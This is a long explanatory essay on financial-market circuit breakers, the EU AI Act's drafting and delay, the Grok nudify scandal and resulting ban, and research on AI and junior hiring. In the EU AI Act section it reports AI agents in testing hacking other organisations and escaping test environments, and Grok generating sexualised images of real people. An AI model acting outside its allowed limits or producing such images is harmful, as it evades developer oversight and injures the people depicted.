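The share market offers a rough comparison. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, including those of Accenture, a consulting firm, but other exchanges did not have to follow. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that orders went elsewhere and the shares kept falling. Accenture, which had traded at about $40, reached one cent at 2:47:54. CME Group had an interest in making its own pause look good, but the comparison is still useful because all E-mini trading went through one exchange, so a pause there stopped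 everyone.

### How limits and halts work

The Chicago pause was designed to interrupt cascades of "stop orders", the instructions many investors leave to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to set off a stop order, which can push it down further and set off another. Before carrying out stop orders, the exchange's computers checked whether the orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. If so, trading stopped for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during that time. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day.

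Regulators had introduced broader halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Some of the selling came from "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which computers calculated how many futures to sell as prices dropped. A presidential commission recommended trading halts in January 1988, and the SEC approved them that October.

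| Adopted | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | The Dow falls 250 or 400 points in a day | All share trading stops for one or two hours |
| June 2010 | One share's price changes by 10% within five minutes | Trading in that share stops everywhere in the US for five minutes |
| 2012, in force from 2013 | An order would trade outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies | The trade can't happen; if the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes |
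| 2012, in force from 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

The market-wide trading halts did not take effect on 6 May 2010. By then the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which the index didn't quite reach, and it did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The original limits, set in points, had also become outdated as the index rose. A fall of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow in 1988 but a much smaller share later. The SEC raised the limit to 350 points, but in October 1997 trading still stopped after a fall of less than 5%. The SEC switched to percentages the next year.

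Regulators responded very quickly in 2010, taking about five weeks. They issued preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to their chairmen, Schapiro and Gensler, and on 10 June the SEC approved trading halts for the shares in the S&P 500. It helped that the SEC did not need a new law, that the exchanges could carry out the decision by changing their software, and that the halts began as a temporary pilot, which the SEC could correct or drop.

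The first version stopped trading only after a price had moved by 10%, so a single mistaken trade could go through and cause a halt. The price bands approved in 2012 fixed this by blocking such trades in advance, but they did not take effect until almost three years after the crash.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The new price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015. Worries about China's economy sent the S&P 500 down about 5% soon after the opening. This was too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands stopped trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds.

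Some of these halts made things worse. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and is itself traded like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With many of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, traders could not tell what the funds were worth and stopped buying them. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell by more than 20%, about four times as much as the index. Some funds reopened, hit their price bands and were halted again several times. The exchanges later changed their procedures for restarting trading, which had received less attention than the procedures for halting it.

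In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% halt stopped trading across the whole market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading restarted each time without a repeat of the one-cent prices of 2010, and the index never reached the 13% limit, but it closed 12% down on the 16th. The halts could not prevent such losses, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A pause can correct a fall caused by trading itself, as in 2010, but when the bad news is real, it only gives investors time to take in the news.

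A badly chosen limit can also cause the panic it was meant to stop. On 1 January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts. A 5% fall would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The two limits were so close together that after the first pause, investors rushed to sell before the second could stop them from selling. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it had been open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

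### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

Exchanges are responsible for market-wide limits, but in November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring each broker to have systems that block mistaken orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011.

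On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not tested what remained, so it kept sending orders.

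When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unintended purchases of about $3.5 billion and sales of $3.15 billion.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these trades accumulated, but had not linked it to any system that could stop an order. Its monitoring screen showed neither the limits nor any warning, so staff could catch a breach only if they were watching and remembered the limit. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. They then made a reasonable guess and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

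Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data once the market opened. The firm fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and concluded that Knight satisfied the new rule.

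The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight could no longer easily escape its losses by having the trades cancelled, because the SEC had approved clearer standards for cancellations after the flash crash. Under those standards, the exchanges reversed trades in only six stocks.

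The rule was sound, since a working control of the kind it required would have stopped the orders early. But the SEC relied on firms to judge their own compliance, and it discovered the failure to comply only after the loss. The first British Factory Acts had failed in a similar way because nobody was paid to check the mills.

### Deciding before the machine acts

The flash crash partly answers Norbert Wiener's worry that machines act too fast for people to correct them. Nobody could have judged in five seconds whether E-mini trading should stop, but people at the exchange had decided beforehand how large a price jump was too large, so a computer only had to compare two numbers.

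This worked under favourable conditions. Share prices are easy to measure, and there is a long record of how much they normally move. Share trades go through exchanges that the SEC oversees, so it could make them all stop trading at once. A false alarm stops trading for only a few minutes. A similar safeguard would be much harder to build for a danger that has no agreed measure, or that doesn't pass through any system the authorities control.

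Much of this protection also came from experience. The Chicago pause was in place before it was needed, but the market-wide halts came after the crash of 1987, the single-share halts after the crash of 2010, and the better reopening rules after the confusion of 2015. The exchanges could learn this way because they could cancel the worst trades and open again the next morning.

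## The EU AI Act, 2021–2026: a law begun before the harm

Stock exchanges added most of their safeguards after something had gone wrong, but the European Union (EU) tried to regulate AI earlier. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to the technology.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
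|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 8 December 2023 | The European Parliament and national governments agree on a text | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 8 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 12 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 12 |

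The whole process took 63 months, and for the last twelve of them developers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

Parts of the Act were reactive from the start. Three months before the proposal, the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk scores. The final law also bans collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial-recognition databases, which the American company Clearview AI had already done. The rules for general-purpose models are a better example of regulating in advance, but the Commission's proposal didn't contain them.

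### How general-purpose models got in

The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and required labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). The final law kept these categories, as EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Under the proposal, a company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have been responsible for the tool's accuracy, even though only the model's developer knew how the model had been trained.

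National governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. They had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already included a section on it. Parliament proposed stricter duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups, but failed.

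Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the two levels of the compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also look for weaknesses by attacking their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

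### A threshold that may age

The negotiators needed a way to identify models with systemic risk before anyone had seen what the models could do, so they chose a threshold based on the computation used in training. The Act presumes systemic risk if training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. In December 2023 the Commission thought this covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold is practical because developers can estimate the computation before they start training. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses a computation threshold.

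But the threshold doesn't count the computation a model does when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues report that increasing this has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the model generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of replying in 500, it uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but it remains under the threshold.

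The problem is smaller than this suggests, because the Act's definition of training includes later refinements such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Bengio and colleagues also report that models still improve with more computation in initial training, so the most capable models are probably above the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss a smaller model that better methods have made dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover more models that are far behind the frontier.

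The Act allows for both errors. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer above it can argue for an exemption. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or national governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. This is far quicker than passing a new law, but someone first has to notice that the threshold has stopped working.

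### The Omnibus delay

By 2025, preparations for applying the rules on high-risk systems were behind schedule. The Act requires these systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, and relies on technical standards to explain what this means in practice. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But the standards were late, and many of the national authorities that were supposed to check companies were not in place on time.

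In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed two sets of duties:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
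- High-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The law firm Garrigues wrote in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that it had come "at the very last minute".

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that standards and authorities were missing, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presented the amendment as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

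The first reason is stronger, because it is hard to defend fining a company for missing a requirement that nobody has yet explained. The competitiveness argument would apply even if the standards were ready, so it could justify another postponement in 2027.

The wider package also proposed changes to data-protection law, and civil-society groups called the package a rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities worried about postponing central protections while AI was changing so fast.

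Another objection is that the Act exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a CV-screening program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without ever meeting the new requirements. The delay gave companies sixteen more months to bring exempt systems to market. Developers update software often, which may limit the exemption's effect, but an employer could keep using an old version for years.

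Job applicants rejected by a hiring algorithm will have waited for this protection for more than six and a half years after the law was proposed. Four of those years come after the political agreement of December 2023, so most of the wait is implementation lag. By contrast, the American drug bill of 1933 spent five years in Congress and then took effect fairly quickly.

### The first investigations

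The Omnibus didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the regulator. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't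 mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model.

On 31 July, two days before the Act's enforcement powers began, EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of AI acting outside human control. That duty had applied for almost a year, so the EU had anticipated this kind of harm and legislated in time, but the rule did not prevent it. The rule may still have helped officials learn of the incidents, since both companies reported to them before going public.

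In October the Commission sent the two companies requests for information about the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the investigation the first test of the Act's enforcement. The Act may not apply, because the agents were still in testing and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

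The Act gives the official some support, because its exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But a company could reasonably answer that it never meant to run such a test. The exemption makes sense if the danger begins when a company puts a product on sale, though models that can act by themselves may be dangerous before then.

### Undressing people in photographs

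The Act as first agreed also had a gap unrelated to advanced models. It did not ban apps that create fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. These apps have been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September 2023, three months before negotiators settled the Act, more than twenty girls in Almendralejo, a small town in Spain, learned that boys had used such an app on their pictures. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the original prohibitions, which include social scoring and reading workers' emotions, but none concerns intimate images.

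The Act did require people to label deepfakes. A label would have done little for the girls in Almendralejo, because the gossip about them was humiliating whether or not their classmates believed the pictures were real. In 2024 the EU separately told its member states to make sharing such images a crime, but gave them until June 2027 to do so.

A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, changed this. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, and it publicly posted pictures of women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That figure comes from a sample and includes images of people in swimwear and images whose subjects may have consented, but even a small fraction of it would mean a great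 many victims.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on the 12th. The Commission followed on the 26th under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X restricted the editing of real people's pictures in mid-January, but journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised images afterwards. These first measures all relied on existing laws or public pressure.

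Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the platforms. He told Entrevue he therefore decided to target the technology. The Omnibus was already before Parliament, and legislators added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

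The response took eleven months from the first week of January. Recognizing the problem took days, deciding how to respond took about four months, and companies had seven more months to comply.

### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council prohibit selling or providing an AI system meant to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They also prohibit selling or providing a system without adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result. Using an AI system to make such material is banned too. The rule on safeguards matters most for Grok, because without it xAI could have defended itself by saying that a general chatbot is not designed to undress people.

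But the ban covers only images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It does not cover a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent. The rule would therefore still allow many of the images that caused the scandal, though other laws may cover them.

Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports doubts about whether national authorities have the legal powers to enforce the ban. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, also objects that victims must show they are identifiable in the image. But the law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push at least the large companies to think more about safeguards. Small operators outside Europe will be harder to reach, but they still need app stores or search engines to find customers. On the day the ban took effect,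 the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about these apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The American law

The United States had acted earlier on the same problem. In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, circulated fake nude pictures of his classmates, and one victim's family spent months trying to get them removed from Snapchat. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that began a year after the signing.

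| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Widely reported school case | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Law signed | May 2025, after 19 months | July 2026, after 34 months |
| Duties on companies apply | May 2026, after 31 months | December 2026, after 39 months |

Measured from comparable starting points, the United States was eight months faster than the EU, or fifteen months faster counting only the time to pass a law. The EU's time of eleven months seems short only because the count starts with Grok.

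The American law, however, leaves the apps alone and deals with images after someone has published them. Free-speech groups object that a platform with 48 hours to decide will delete lawful pictures to be safe. The European ban tries to stop people from making the images. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that removing content after the harm was done was not nearly enough (Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026)). She is right about the individual victim, who can't make classmates forget a picture. But an American victim can at least hold a platform to the 48-hour deadline, which did not exist when the Grok scandal occurred.

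### Too slow, or quick because the law was there?

Euronews (2026) quotes Lagodinsky as saying that "legislative processes are much slower than innovation". He says governments can cope only by using a general framework based on risk, to which the Commission can add new technologies. Both people who think the law came too slowly and people who think the framework made a fast amendment possible can cite his remarks.

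There is good evidence that the framework helped. The original Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, while the Omnibus took eight. Legislators who wanted to ban the apps could add two entries to the Act's list of prohibitions, because the Act already provided a regulator, a system of fines and a definition of AI.

But the Commission could not have banned the apps alone. It can add technologies to the high-risk list, whereas a new prohibition needs an amendment that Parliament and national governments both pass. One amendment, the Omnibus, was already under way when the Grok scandal broke, and Parliament and the governments had to finish it before 2 August to postpone the high-risk duties in time. Similarly, the 1937 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led Congress to add a clause to a drug bill already before it. Without the Omnibus, a separate bill to ban the apps might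 well have taken years.

The framework also did not make legislators notice the victims sooner. Negotiators agreed on the Act's list of prohibited practices in 2023, when the Almendralejo case was already international news, but legislators added the apps only after a scandal involving one of the world's best-known companies. By then some of the victims were politicians. Entrevue cites a study by Agora Digital Transformation, a German think tank, that linked fifty European parliamentarians to deepfake pornography.

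The view that the law came too slowly therefore fits the case of intimate images better, although the existing framework probably saved a year or more once legislators wanted to act. The record is better for general-purpose models, because the EU had binding duties in place before AI agents broke into anyone's systems. Whether those duties reduce harm depends on enforcement, which began only in August 2026.

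## Jobs and AI, 2022–2026: how workers and employment policy have adjusted

The EU AI Act regulates how employers may use AI to choose and monitor staff, but it offers nothing to people whose work AI takes over. They mostly have to adapt on their own, by learning another skill or finding another kind of job. Four years after ChatGPT's release, total employment shows little sign of damage, but people in their early twenties are struggling to find a first professional job. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

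### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence. It uses ADP payroll records to follow a fixed set of American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people full-time. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

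Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, while it rose by about 10% in the rest. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

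The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners. Young people already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did most other workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused all of the gap. They checked several other explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| What the comparison allows for | Employment change in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
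|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimated effect of AI the most, and that change is hard to interpret. If language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But young graduates may also have had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

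The gap was also much smaller in a national survey, at 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At the ADP firms, which are larger than the average employer, it was 13.2 points over the same period. The 19% figure therefore probably overstates what has happened to young Americans in general.

### Remote work or AI?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have blamed AI too quickly. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone works from home, so remote work gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that can be done from home are also largely the ones exposed to AI. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom.

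Lambert and Schindler compared the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, up to 2025. When they considered each factor separately, exposure two standard deviations higher in an occupation predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often until they could not detect it.

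Timing also favours their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on their own payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that they identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job titles and work histories.

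Two rankings of occupations this similar are hard to separate, however much data there is. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by looking at when firms bought an AI tool. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that kept their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft. GitHub began selling companies Copilot, an assistant that writes code, in January 2023. The firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on a schedule fixed before Copilot existed, and buying a new tool was easier during a review because lawyers and security staff were already involved. Some firms therefore adopted Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

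A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Most reviews did not lead a firm to adopt Copilot early, so the effect on the firms that did was larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these firms hired 29% fewer technical workers, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while firms hired as many experienced ones as before. Again, the number of people who left or lost their jobs did not rise.

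Remote work can't easily explain this result, because a firm's review date should be unrelated to how many of its staff work from home. Dillon works for Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that Copilot saves labour, but the design is much stronger than a comparison of occupations. The study also partly supports the sceptics, because hiring slowed sharply even at firms that never bought Copilot, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic causes. They studied large firms, so they can't say whether the rejected applicants found programming work at smaller ones.

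### Where are the unemployed graduates?

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when one should have appeared if AI were shutting large numbers of them out of work. The paper used the US government's monthly household survey and compared June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

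Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the hiring evidence, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The result suggests that graduates are still finding work, which is one kind of adaptation, but it doesn't show whether the work is as good.

Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20–24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, although total employment in those occupations had grown by 1.8%. These figures come from an ifo Institute indicator published on 9 November and reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the EU, but it counted everyone up to 29 as young, which could hide a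 problem confined to the youngest. In Canada, a government study found that youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI might replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

### What slow adoption does

The effects are hard to find partly because many firms have barely started using AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about it every two weeks. In September 2023, only 3.7% used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The 2023 figure isn't comparable with the later ones because in November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function,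 not only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

These figures give every firm equal weight, whatever its size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October release that the share was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. Firms that use AI can also use it very little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

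When adoption is slow, a firm that needs fewer people can wait for some to retire or resign, and new businesses have time to grow and hire. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) tried to estimate how much the pace of adoption matters. In their model, AI makes existing products cheaper to produce, which reduces the labour they need, and also makes new products worth developing. The job losses come first because firms need time to expand and new products need time to find customers. If the whole efficiency gain arrives at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6%. If it arrives over seven years, they fall by only about 0.25% and then recover.

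That is a calculation about a simplified economy, and both economists work for micro1, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. But the history they cite makes the mechanism believable. As computers spread, American firms founded in 1978 or later came to account for 42% of payroll employment by 1998. The economists also warn that lost jobs appear in statistics sooner than new kinds of jobs, so early figures can make the damage look worse than it is.

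Slow adoption also affects who is harmed. If firms shrink by not hiring, people who already have jobs keep them and most of the harm falls on beginners. This hardly shows in national averages. In the ADP data, people aged 22–25 are less than a tenth of all workers, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. Their employment in those jobs fell by 11%, which reduced total employment by at most 0.6%. The average wage in Britain during Engels' pause similarly hid what happened to the hand-loom weavers.

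### Telephone operators and factory towns

Among telephone operators, by contrast, the people already in the job lost most. In the early twentieth century, an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by plugging a cable into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed automatic switches in more than half of the American network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares cities that automated at different times. When a city automated, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80%.

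Women who came of age after their city mechanized its telephone exchanges were as likely to have jobs as those in cities that had not yet done so, because offices were hiring typists and secretaries and restaurants were hiring waitresses. But women who were already operators when the machines arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work than operators elsewhere.

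Automatic telephone switching spread slowly. An inventor patented it in 1891, and AT&T's Bell System closed its last manual exchange only in 1978. But each city usually changed over in a single night, so the operators there got little benefit from the slow national pace. AI could displace workers in an occupation just as suddenly if many employers decide at about the same time that a system is good enough to replace them.

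The "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that began in the 1990s and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, did more lasting damage. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American local economies by how much they relied on industries that competed with China. It found that employment and incomes in the affected places were still depressed in 2019, although the competition had stopped growing around 2010 and the national unemployment rate was below 4%. Over the whole period, import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. About 86% of those losses appeared as lower overall employment, so very few were offset by other work.

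*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by the same researchers and other colleagues, found that the number of jobs in these places eventually recovered. But most of the new jobs went to young people and immigrants, often in low-paid services, and the former factory workers did not fully recover their earnings. As in the telephone cities, many of the people who lived through the change did not adapt, even though the place did.

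AI's first effects may be easier to recover from, because a 23-year-old can change plans more easily than a 50-year-old machinist, and many exposed office jobs are in cities with many other employers. But a bad start to a career is expensive. The economist Philip Oreopoulos and his colleagues found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less and took around ten years to catch up.

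### Programmes for people who lose jobs

The United States once had a programme for a similar problem, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered training and more than two years of income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports or to a factory's move abroad. In 2012, the research company Mathematica found that participants were earning less after four years than similar unemployed workers. But people who join such a programme may have worse prospects to begin with. The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they were no longer earning more by the end.

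The programme could no longer accept new groups of workers from 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, because Congress had not renewed it. It would not have covered someone replaced by software anyway, unless trade was also involved.

General retraining has a weaker record. A large randomised trial of the main federal programmes by Mathematica found that help from employment counsellors raised earnings, but that adding money for training had no clear further effect over about two and a half years. Programmes that train people for a particular industry, with employers' help, do better. A 2022 review of randomised trials by Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that these programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But they screen applicants for ability and motivation, so a government could not expect the same results from everyone who loses a job. They also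 depend on knowing which occupations will still need workers in a few years, which AI makes harder to predict.

Measures aimed at AI do little to replace lost work. In September 2026 California banned dismissals decided by AI alone, after its governor vetoed a similar bill the year before. The ban may protect workers from an AI's mistakes, but employers can still replace staff with AI as long as a person makes the decision. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason. This could help officials recognize job losses from automation sooner if employers answer honestly, but it doesn't help the workers being laid off.

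Both measures also deal with dismissals, but the best evidence of harm so far is about people who weren't hired. Liu makes the related criticism that social protection in general often starts only after someone has formally lost a job. An applicant who never had a job doesn't appear on a layoff notice and may not qualify for unemployment benefit.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has recommended training, better monitoring and more opportunities for first work experience. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among employers using AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut them. Where AI had contributed to the cuts, 47% of employers said early-career workers had suffered more than experienced ones, and 9% said the reverse.

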